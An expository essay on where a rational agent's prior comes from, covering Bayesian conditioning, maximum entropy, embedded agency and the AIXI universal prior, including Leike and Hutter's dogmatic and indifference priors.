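# Where an agent's prior comes from: attempts to build one that does not assume its facts

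## What it means for a prior to contain an assumption

In probability theory and decision theory, a prior is the set of probabilities that an agent starts from, before it considers any evidence. Any agent, whether a person or a computer program, needs a prior because what it learns from an observation depends on how probable it thought the competing explanations were beforehand. Philosophers call the question of where a prior should come from the problem of the priors. Researchers in agent foundations, who study what a rational agent would be in principle, face a harder form of this problem because each agent they consider is part of the world it reasons about.

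The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core rules of the standard account. First, an agent's probabilities must be non-negative, add together for mutually exclusive possibilities, and sum to one overall. Second, when the agent learns that E is true, it must conditionalise, which means setting the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one again. The new probability of X is P(X and E) divided by P(E). Because the factor is common, the ratios between the remaining probabilities stay the same, so if the agent thought one remaining possibility twice as probable as another, it still does.

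Decision theory adds the rule that the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a walker can take a short path over a footbridge or a long road around. She thinks there is a 1/2 probability that floods have carried the bridge away. The path is worth 10 to her if the bridge stands and −20 if it is gone, and the road is worth 0 either way. The path then has an expected utility of −5, so she takes the road. Before she sets off, a farmer tells her that the bridge stands. He is certain to say this if it is true, but he would also say it with probability 1/9 if the bridge were gone, since he seldom goes down to the river.

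| | Prior | Probability of the farmer's report | Product | After conditionalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge stands | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| Bridge is gone | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0.1 |

The path is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and she takes it.

### Assumptions are relative to a wider prior

A second walker has met no farmer but starts at 0.9 and 0.1. She makes the same choice as the first, and nobody could tell from their probabilities for the bridge which of them had met the farmer. Her prior is what an even prior would become after a report like the farmer's, although she received no such report.

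A prior contains an assumption when it treats a fact as settled, or strongly favours it, though the agent has no evidence for it. One can identify the assumption only by comparing the prior with a wider prior that leaves the fact open.

In 1982, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that, for two distributions P and Q over the same states, Q can come from P by conditioning on some event in a larger space of possibilities if and only if there is a number B such that Q(s) ≤ B × P(s) for every state s. *Superconditioning*, by the philosopher Simon Huttegger (2024), extends their result.

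If conditioning on an event E turns P into Q, then P(s) is at least the probability of s and E together, which equals P(E) × Q(s), so Q(s) ≤ B × P(s) holds with B = 1/P(E). Conversely, given such a B, we can define an event E that has probability Q(s) / (B × P(s)) in each state s. The inequality keeps this probability from exceeding one, and conditioning on E yields Q. For the walker, B is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so E has probability 1 if the bridge stands and 1/9 if it is gone.

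With finitely many states, the condition requires only that P give some probability to every state that Q does. Any prior over a finite list is therefore the uniform prior plus an assumption. But the uniform prior can equally contain an assumption relative to a lopsided one. For example, if two states have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, conditioning on an event with probability 1/9 in the first state and 1 in the second makes them equally likely.

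Infinite lists are more restrictive. If P halves with each whole number (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and Q gives the number n probability 1/(n(n+1)), the ratio of Q to P grows without limit, so conditioning P on an event can never produce Q. There is also no uniform prior to use instead, because equal positive probabilities, however small, would add up to more than one.

Diaconis and Zabell's theorem guarantees only that a suitable event exists. Huttegger studies it for a different purpose, to ask whether a change of mind could count as learning when the agent can't name the evidence for it, as after glimpsing a chair in a dim room. He warns that the event may be a mathematical artefact with no real content. In his example, an agent shifts to one of two states of mind, and in either one is 90% sure of being in the other. Both states are plainly defective, yet conditioning on an event can still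 represent the shift. So the complaint that a prior "has an assumption built in" means little until whoever makes it names the wider prior and says what the event stands for, which is easy in the walker's case but will often be harder.

### The regress

The wider prior needs a source too. Someone chose to give the bridge two states. If the walker had counted "damaged but passable" as a third, an even split would have given "gone" a probability of 1/3. One could defend the choice of two states by appeal to a still wider prior, over ways of describing bridges, but that prior would also need a source. The larger space in the theorem has its own probability distribution, so each step up replaces one unexplained distribution with another. Robin Hanson's pre-priors, which concern how an agent came by its prior, are another such step. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* objects that Hanson's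 condition does not explain how an agent that fails it should come to meet it.

Work on decision problems tends to hide the regress. The essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that theorists usually give the agent in a thought experiment exactly the probabilities in the problem's description, without asking how it got the correct prior.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a way to separate good assumptions from bad, but it does little to stop the regress for an agent at the start. He asks why it seems fine to be confident without evidence that our senses are reliable, but not that spacetime is non-Euclidean, when both beliefs bring us closer to the truth. He suggests that spacetime could easily have been different, and that a rational prior would also have led to true beliefs if it had been. That does seem to capture the difference, but to apply it, the agent would already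 have to know which alternatives could easily have been true.

### When data make the prior matter less

For many purposes the choice of prior doesn't matter much, because enough evidence outweighs it. Suppose both walkers meet more farmers, each as reliable as the first and independent of the rest, and all of them say that the bridge stands. The gap between the two women's probabilities starts at 0.4 and falls to about 0.09 after one report, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three.

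David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it for an agent that predicts with a distribution Q while its observations come from a distribution P. If every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q (a condition called absolute continuity), then with probability one under P, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with two people who watch flips of a coin of unknown bias. If their different priors agree on which events have probability zero, they will come to agree about the bias and about any future event, such as whether more than half of the remaining flips will be heads.

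The theorem gives no time limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that the long run may be too long. In two situations, waiting doesn't help at all.

In one case, the prior gives the truth probability zero. Conditionalising only removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the walker gave zero probability to the river having changed course, she will still give it zero however many farmers tell her it has. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge, which is close to a full converse of the merging result.

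Some Bayesians propose to forbid zeros through a norm called regularity, which requires every consistent proposition to have positive probability. This norm is hard to obey over a continuum. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives the interval from a to b probability b − a, so the probability of an exactly fair coin is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This zero does little harm, because every interval around 0.5 still has some probability and data can concentrate her belief there. Zeros are dangerous when they cover a whole region around the truth, because her belief then cannot concentrate near it.

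The other situation is that of an updateless agent, which never updates its prior. It picks the policy (a rule for what to do after each possible sequence of observations) with the highest expected value under that prior, and follows it whatever it later observes. Its observations determine which part of the policy it carries out but don't change the prior's weights, so if those weights contain a mistake, the agent will always act on it.

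Ordinary Bayesians can also have this problem. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes one who starts out confident that an otherwise inactive God will reward her after death for not eating apples. Nothing she could observe before death bears on this belief, so she never eats apples, even though she updates correctly.

### Is there anything to correct?

Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. The usual argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities should be willing to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays, so she loses $5 either way. Both walkers have coherent priors, so on the subjectivist's view neither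 has made a mistake, and "the second walker assumes that the bridge probably stands" only describes her opinion. Some subjectivists compare priors to the premises of a deduction, because logic can be used to check what follows from the premises but the reasoner chooses them.

The standard complaint about requiring only coherence is that it permits too much. After a hundred black ravens, most people expect the next one to be black, but coherence doesn't require this. A prior that treats every possible sequence of black and white ravens as equally probable is coherent, and it gives the next raven probability 1/2 of being black after a hundred black ones or a million. This prior makes the very strong assumption that no raven carries any information about any other, even though it can look like ignorance. Some subjectivists reply by pointing to theorems on merging, which guarantee that agents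 will come to agree in well-defined circumstances. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) puts the case well, arguing that agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity. But the theorems require the priors to start sufficiently close, and two agents who both assign probability zero to the same true hypothesis can agree forever and both be wrong.

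Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free from bias. The simplest version of this requirement is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them, so each face of an unfamiliar die gets 1/6. Under this principle, the first walker would be right and the second would need to give an explanation.

What counts as "equal" depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading probability evenly over lengths gives a 1/3 chance that the side is at most 2 centimetres, but spreading it evenly over areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 3/15. Objectivists such as Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for a prior that stays the same under a change of units or coordinates, and for the square their approach gives 1/2 whether one uses lengths or areas.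 This is a real improvement on choosing a spread by intuition, but somebody still has to decide which changes of description should make no difference, and that decision is an assumption in the sense above. I don't see how objectivism escapes the regress, though it does make the assumption one stops at much easier to inspect.

### What changes when the agent is part of the world

All of this assumes an agent that can hold a distribution over possible worlds in its head. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can keep in mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she reasons about and tries to affect, made of the same material and smaller than the whole. A prior for Emmy must meet three extra demands.

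Emmy's model of the world has to fit inside her, but an exact one would include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy herself, plus everything else. She therefore can't store even one fully detailed true hypothesis, and the merging theorem's condition may fail from the outset. The property she lacks, some positive probability on the real environment, is called realizability or a grain of truth. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant note, her probabilities can oscillate forever, and her estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad.

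An agent's prior also has to cover the agent herself, including what she will do. If she becomes certain that she won't take some action, she assigns it probability zero, and calculating its expected utility by conditioning on taking it gives 0/0. Her beliefs can also change the facts they are about. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong.

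Emmy also has to compute her prior. A standard Bayesian knows every consequence of her beliefs. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) web version of part of the same work, notes that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. This is called logical uncertainty, and more computing power would not remove all of it. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so Emmy's prior can't be both computable and fully coherent about mathematics.

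An agent has to know all the consequences of its beliefs to avoid every set of bets that is sure to lose, and an embedded agent never does. This weakens the subjectivist's position in a way that the raven example did not, because coherence was supposed to be a requirement that any reasonable agent could meet.

Anyone who proposes a prior for such an agent therefore has to settle five questions:

1. Which possibilities get any probability at all?
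2. What weight does each of them get, and what fixes the weights?
3. What does the prior imply about the agent itself, its workings and its choices?
4. Which logical facts does the prior already contain, and which must the agent work out?
5. Can the agent revise the prior later, and by what rule?

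## The maximum entropy prior

The most direct way to keep unlearned facts out of a prior is to add nothing to what the agent knows. An agent that knows only a list of possibilities would then give each the same probability, as the principle of indifference requires. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes extended this idea to cases where the agent knows more than this, but not enough to fix the probabilities. Under his principle of maximum entropy, the agent chooses the most even distribution that fits what it knows.

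### Indifference and the cube factory

Scientists have long argued from indifference. In *Indifference* (1989), Bas van Fraassen recounts how Daniel Bernoulli argued in the 1730s that the planets' orbits could not lie so close to one plane by chance. Each of the six known orbits tilts at most 7.5° from the sun's equator, out of a possible 90°. Bernoulli gave each planet a 1/12 chance of tilting so little and multiplied the chances, which gives about 3 in 10 million. He had to assume that all tilts are equally probable and that one planet's tilt carries no information about another's. Buffon described the same arrangement by the angles between orbits, out of a possible 180°, and got about 1 in 10 million.

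In van Fraassen's main example, the answer depends on how the problem is described. A factory makes cubes whose sides have a length between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest size it produces, and we want the probability that the next cube's side is below one half. Indifference over lengths gives 1/2. But the side is below one half exactly when the area of a face is below 1/4, so indifference over areas gives 1/4, and by the same reasoning indifference over volumes gives 1/8. Averaging the three answers would not help much, because there is no reason to include only the first three powers of the length.

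Norton (2008) concludes in *Ignorance and Indifference* that complete ignorance cannot be represented by a probability distribution. On his account, someone who knows nothing about the cube believes that its side length is below one half to the same degree as she believes that it is below one quarter. If these degrees of belief were probabilities, the lengths between a quarter and a half would have probability zero, even though she is just as ignorant about those.

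### Jaynes's rule, and a die that averages 4.5

Jaynes uses entropy, which is minus the sum of p log p over all the possibilities, to measure how evenly a distribution is spread. With natural logarithms, a fair die has entropy 1.79, the most that six outcomes allow, and a die certain to land on one face has entropy 0. His rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies the known constraints. With no constraints, the rule gives every possibility the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

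Now suppose someone knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5, whereas a fair die's is 3.5. Many distributions have an average of 4.5. One puts half the weight on 4 and half on 5, but its entropy is only 0.69, and it rules out the other four faces for no reason.

Moving a small probability ε from each of faces 1 and 3 to face 2 leaves the total and the average unchanged. For small ε, it changes the entropy by ε × (log p₁ + log p₃ − 2 log p₂). At the maximum this change must be zero, because otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would raise the entropy. So p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂, and the same argument applies to every three neighbouring faces. Each face's probability is therefore r times that of the face before it, where r is a constant determined by the average. For an average of 4.5, r is about 1.449.

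| Average | r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1.191 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.247 |
| 4.5 | 1.449 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 1.877 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

One argument for using entropy rather than some other measure of evenness comes from counting. Among all possible records of a thousand rolls that average 4.5, those with roughly the frequencies in the table outnumber those with half fours and half fives by a factor of more than 10³⁹⁰. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, accordingly claims that the maximum entropy distribution is by far the most likely to turn up in an experiment, provided that the constraints include everything that actually influences the results. But the count treats every record of rolls as equally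 probable, so the argument still relies on the principle of indifference, applied to a much longer list of possibilities.

The rule applies only to what Jaynes calls testable information, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "the quantity is below 6" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100" is not, even if Jones is usually right.

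### The symmetry answer to the cube

Jaynes thought maximum entropy might be the final answer for a finite list of possibilities. He saw that continuous quantities are harder, because the obvious formula for entropy gives different values when the same quantity is described differently. His corrected formula, minus the integral of p log(p/m), avoids this, but it contains a function m that serves as the even spread. If the agent knows only the range, maximising this entropy just returns m. So the agent can't use maximum entropy to answer the question about the cube until somebody supplies m.

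Jaynes gets m from symmetry, by requiring people with the same information to assign the same probabilities. Two inspectors who measure the cubes in different units, and know nothing about the scale of the factory's products, face the same problem. They must therefore use the same function f, although each length in one inspector's units is q times the length in the other's. This requires f(L) = q × f(qL) for every q, and the solution is f(L) proportional to 1/L. Every doubling of the length then gets equal weight. A doubling of the length is two doublings of the area and three of the volume, so the choice between those descriptions no longer matters. Jaynes calls this the method of transformation groups, after the mathematical name for such a family of changes.

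For this factory, however, the method gives no number. The range from 0 to 1 can be halved infinitely many times (1 to 1/2, 1/2 to 1/4, and so on), and each halving has the same weight, so the weights can't add up to one. The answer of 1/2 for the square discussed earlier depended on its sides being between 1 and 4. If the factory's smallest cube has a side of 1/4, the chance of a side below 1/2 is also 1/2. That chance rises to 0.85 if the smallest side is 1/100, and to 0.95 if it is one millionth.

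Jaynes admits that such distributions can't be normalised, but replies that nobody is ignorant over an infinite range, and that m is only a starting point to which one adds constraints. The first reply is fair, but it means that the agent has to supply the limits of the range. The second wouldn't help if the agent learned the cubes' average side length, because the resulting formula still puts infinite weight near zero.

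The agent also has to know which changes leave the problem the same. Rescaling leads to a prior proportional to 1/L. If the inspectors were unsure where the zero on their ruler lay, the change would instead be a shift, which leads to an even spread over lengths and an answer of 1/2. Jaynes accepts this and insists that a quantity must set a scale, and not just be positive, for the 1/L rule to hold.

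A problem posed by Joseph Bertrand shows that even agreement on the symmetries may not determine the prior. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Different ways of being indifferent give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes claimed that the answer must be 1/2 if it cannot depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, and he used the example to defend the whole method in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973).

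Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three answers from those same symmetries. Jaynes imagined throwing long straws across a circle on the floor. If someone moves the circle, the straw stays where it is but the chord's midpoint changes, and requiring the same distribution before and after gives 1/2. Drory instead throws a dart and draws the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. When the circle moves, the midpoint stays where it is but the chord changes, and the same requirement gives 1/4. Picking a point on the circle and then a direction with a spinner gives 1/3. Jaynes had tested his answer by throwing real straws, but Drory points out that this confirms only that the calculation describes straws. The objection seems decisive to me against the claim that symmetry alone picks out one prior, but it doesn't undermine the method as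 a way of calculating once the procedure is known.

Another of Jaynes's cases shows how easily an "ignorant" prior can contain data. A chemist finds an unlabelled compound, and one sample dissolves in water. Laplace's prior is spread evenly over the possible chances θ of dissolving, so the next sample has a probability of only 2/3 of dissolving. Jaynes's symmetry argument leads to a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which puts nearly all its weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1, so after one success the chemist is practically sure that the other samples will dissolve too. Updating Jaynes's prior on one success and one failure gives Laplace's prior. Laplace's prior therefore contains two observations that nobody made, relative to Jaynes's. Jaynes says that it suits someone who already knows that both results are possible.

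### Friedman and Shimony's result

These difficulties don't arise on a finite list with a clear constraint, but the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found another one in 1971. Friedman's *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973) restates it. The difficulty concerns an agent who begins with no constraint, then learns one, and applies Jaynes's rule both times.

Before it learns anything, the agent gives a roll of 3 or 4 a probability of 1/3. After it learns the die's average, the table shows that this probability becomes 0.32 if the average is 4, 0.28 if it is 4.5 and 0.21 if it is 5. An average the same distance below 3.5 gives the same probability. The probability falls for every average except 3.5, where it stays at 1/3.

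Conditionalising doesn't allow this. An agent that expects to conditionalise must have a current probability equal to the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece of news is. If some of the later values are below 1/3 and none are above, their average is below 1/3 unless the agent gives the lower values zero probability. So the agent must have been certain beforehand that the average roll would turn out to be 3.5, and therefore that it would learn nothing from the news. Friedman and Shimony's own example was the energy of a physical system, where the agent would have to be certain that the surroundings were infinitely hot.

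The same problem arises if the agent learns only that the average lies in some interval. The maximum entropy distribution then has as its average the point of the interval nearest to 3.5. Friedman shows that the agent must therefore have been certain beforehand that the interval would contain 3.5.

Diaconis and Zabell's theorem implies that each move taken alone, such as the one from the fair die to the row for 4.5, could still come from conditioning on some event. But Friedman and Shimony's argument shows that, except in the trivial case, those events can't together be the set of possible reports from which the agent was waiting to hear one.

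### Is a constraint an event?

Jaynes's defenders answered quickly. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that "the average is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman replied that this assumes the rule in dispute. His objection looks right, since someone who has tested a die for a year and someone who has just picked it up may both expect an average of 3.5, but a run of sixes should affect their expectations very differently. Gage and Hestenes argued that the even prior already implies an average of 3.5. Friedman answered that it implies only an estimate of 3.5, which evidence could not change if one were certain it was correct.

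A better defence is that a constraint isn't an event, so the agent never conditions on it. The possibilities for one roll are the six faces. "The roll is even" is a set of faces and has a probability, but no set of faces amounts to "the average is 4.5", which is a condition on the distribution. The agent had no prior probability for it, so Friedman and Shimony's weighted average doesn't exist. A related comment under *Putting in the Numbers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that to treat the average as an event, one must first assume that the die has unknown weights and add those weights to the list of possibilities.

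This clears the rule of contradiction. But it helps much less if the rule is supposed to provide a prior for an agent that learns, because such an agent finds out about averages by watching rolls, which are events. The question is then what happens when the list includes those rolls.

One way to extend it is to list every possible sequence of rolls. With no constraints, maximum entropy makes all the sequences equally probable. If the agent then learns that a hundred rolls averaged 4.5, without seeing the individual rolls, its probabilities for any one of them come out close to the row for 4.5. So here conditioning and Jaynes's rule nearly agree. But this agreement has exactly the drawback that Friedman and Shimony identified, since the agent beforehand gave an average of 4.5 or more a probability below one in a hundred million. The agent also still gives every face a probability of 1/6 on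 the next roll, outside the hundred. A comment under *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* makes this point about coin flips, where the probability stays at 1/2 however many flips the agent sees. This prior treats trials as independent, as the raven prior does, although Jaynes regarded that independence as the result of not assuming any correlation.

The other way is to list the possible weights of the die, as the comment suggests. For a three-sided die with an average of 2.5, maximum entropy gives the faces probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. An agent that starts with all sets of weights equally probable and conditions on the average gets 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. The numbers are close, but the second agent can learn from rolls because it started with a prior over weights, which somebody had to choose.

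### What an embedded agent would still have to supply

Maximum entropy can complete a prior only after someone has listed the possibilities, and an embedded agent's list includes its own acts. Unless a constraint connects those acts to something else, maximum entropy makes them independent of everything else. Without such a constraint, an agent with an exact copy in another room would start out treating its own choice as no evidence about the copy's choice.

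The maximum entropy method also needs a source for its constraints. Friedman notes that no finite amount of evidence fixes an expected value exactly, so it takes judgement to turn a run of rolls into "the average is 4.5". It also takes judgement to record the average rather than, say, the share of sixes. Jaynes says that only agreement with experiment can show whether everything relevant has been included. He leaves the user to choose what to include, but an embedded agent has no user outside it to do this.

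The maximum entropy prior can also be hard to compute. The die problem required solving one equation in one unknown, but a world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to list. If the constraints are logical statements about those facts, nobody knows a fast general method even for checking whether any state satisfies them all.

Mathematics makes this worse, because an agent applying Jaynes's rule must already know what its constraints imply. Suppose an agent accepts the definition of pi and wants the probability that pi's trillionth digit is 7. The definition settles the digit, so the only distribution that fits gives 7 a probability of 0 or 1, and the agent can't tell which until it calculates the digit. If it says 1/10 in the meantime, it is treating ten digits as possible when nine are not, and maximum entropy gives it no way to decide which impossible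 cases to include. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, explains that the principle needs generalising before it can apply to first-order inductive logic, and agent foundations researchers have looked for a logical counterpart that an agent could compute.

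## AIXI and the universal prior

Jaynes's rule needs somebody to list the possibilities first. In 1960 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior, in which the list is every program that a computer can run. Each program is a hypothesis about what produces the agent's observations, and shorter programs get more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that uses this prior to make predictions and choose actions.

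### The weight of a program

The weights come from applying the principle of indifference to the digits of a code. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose the code is 0 for the carrot, 10 for the apple and 11 for the orange, so the first digit separates vegetables from fruit. An agent that is indifferent about each digit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code word of n digits always gets probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n fair coin flips produce it. If the code instead used a different single letter for each item, all three would get 1/3.

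Solomonoff's code is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer if its input begins with a suitable interpreter. The particular machine one picks is the reference machine. Its programs are the code words, and each program stands for the sequence of bits it prints. If we feed the machine coin flips, the universal prior M gives a string x the probability that the output begins with x:

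M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that merely extend another program in it, so nothing is counted twice. After seeing x, the agent assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, which amounts to discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data.

Let M_T be the distribution that results from feeding coin flips to any other computer T. If an interpreter for T takes 100 bits, the first 100 flips match that interpreter with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and from then on the reference machine behaves exactly like T. So M(x) ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × M_T(x) for every x. This property, called dominance, holds for every computable process that could generate the data, including random ones, with a constant that depends on the process. The universal prior therefore satisfies the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem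 whenever the world is computable.

Dominance also limits how many mistakes the agent can make. Suppose a program of K bits prints the true sequence, and the agent always guesses the bit it finds more probable. The program's output always matches the bits observed so far, so M always gives those bits a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Each wrong guess cuts this probability by at least half, because the agent gave the bit that appeared a probability of at most 1/2. The agent can therefore make at most K mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the agent makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a billion bits.

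### AIXI's rule and what it takes for granted

AIXI acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. AIXI works out how much reward each policy would earn in each environment, averages over the environments by weight, and follows the policy with the highest average:

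π* = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to between 0 and 1. After each round, AIXI conditions on what it saw, given the action it took.

This approach assumes a good deal before the first observation, although it looks close to assuming nothing. It requires the world to be computable. This still allows for chance, since, as Sunehag and Hutter note, one can rewrite the mixture over deterministic programs as a mixture over stochastic environments. But it excludes any world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

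Someone also has to choose the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. The agent has a fixed channel for sending actions and receiving observations, and no environment in the sum has to describe the agent's own hardware. In this respect AIXI is like Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency", who is outside the game he plays.

The last assumption is unlimited computation. M is a sum over infinitely many programs, many of which never finish, so no real computer can calculate it exactly. AIXI also never needs a probability for the trillionth digit of pi, because it can run the program that prints it. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes a computable substitute that gives equal weight to every program of at most N bits that runs within T steps. The commenter argues that a similar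 limit on mistakes still holds, relative to any predictor within those length and time bounds. Another commenter replies that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, which would take enormous computation to simulate. So the substitute may predict well, but it gives up the grain of truth that made the universal prior attractive.

### Changing the reference machine

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates how much the choice of machine matters with an awkward variant of the programming language Python. The variant ignores every character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Writing a whole program this way would make it about ten times as long, but a programmer can write only the command exec this way and follow it with an ordinary program in quotation marks, which exec then runs. The awkward language therefore adds only about forty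 characters, however long the program is.

The invariance theorem generalises this. For any two universal machines, the shortest program for a given output on one is at most c bits longer than on the other, where c is the length of an interpreter and doesn't depend on the output. If c is 300, switching machines adds at most 300 to the limit on mistakes, which is harmless over a long enough sequence but not over a short one. If the shortest program for the data has more than m bits, the agent could get all of its first m predictions wrong without exceeding the limit.

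Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by Diaconis and Zabell's theorem the choice of machine is an assumption in the sense defined earlier. For prediction, the effect of this assumption fades as data accumulate.

An agent may not correct errors in its prior as a predictor does, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but in general not the value of actions it never takes. If its prior is wrong about one of these actions, the error can keep AIXI from ever taking the action that would correct it.

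### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turn this into a theorem. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however foolish. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior is

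ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior for some reference machine. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/(1+ε) on ν and ε/(1+ε) on ξ.

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever in each round, and π is "always pull left". The left lever gives a reward of 0.1. The right lever in fact gives a reward of 1, and under the ordinary mixture, switching to it already has an estimated value of 0.8. With ε = 0.01, the agent's calculation is as follows.

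| | In ν (weight 0.990) | In ξ (weight 0.0099) | Under the dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch to right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The agent pulls left and receives 0.1. Both ν and ξ gave that result the same probability, so their weights don't change, and the table is still the same after a million rounds. Unlike the Bayesian who never eats apples, whose belief nothing in her lifetime could test, the agent could refute ν with a single pull of the right-hand lever, but it never makes one.

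According to the theorem, an agent with this prior follows π as long as π's expected reward under ξ is greater than ε. In the example, the left lever would have to become almost worthless before the agent tried the other one. A comment under *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* describes a hypothetical AIXI that only prints "I am stupid". One could try to stop it by withholding all reward, but if ε is small enough, an occasional stray reward, for example from a cosmic ray, might keep it printing.

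Leike and Hutter also calculate that running the good machine's programs on the bad machine takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, or about seven for ε = 0.01. With this prior, an agent that only predicts would therefore make about seven more mistakes over its whole existence, while the agent at the levers forever loses nine tenths of the reward it could have had.

The same construction works in more familiar problems. If the task is to predict bits for reward and π gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI scores 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. It can get stuck in any loop that yields some reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from π and giving the copy far more weight. The construction fails for an agent that cares only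 about the next reward, because future punishment does not deter it. Leike and Hutter also exempt a class of fully observable environments in which no action is irreversible, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### Indifference, and the loss of a standard

A second construction, for an agent that cares only about its first m rounds, makes the agent's actions irrelevant. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. If the third bit of the mask is 1, the machine swaps the agent's third action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. Since all masks are equally probable, the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected value, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks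 ties. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. They regard its machine as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and the tie disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but how these agents rank on that measure depends on the machine used to define the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter show that with a different machine, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest.

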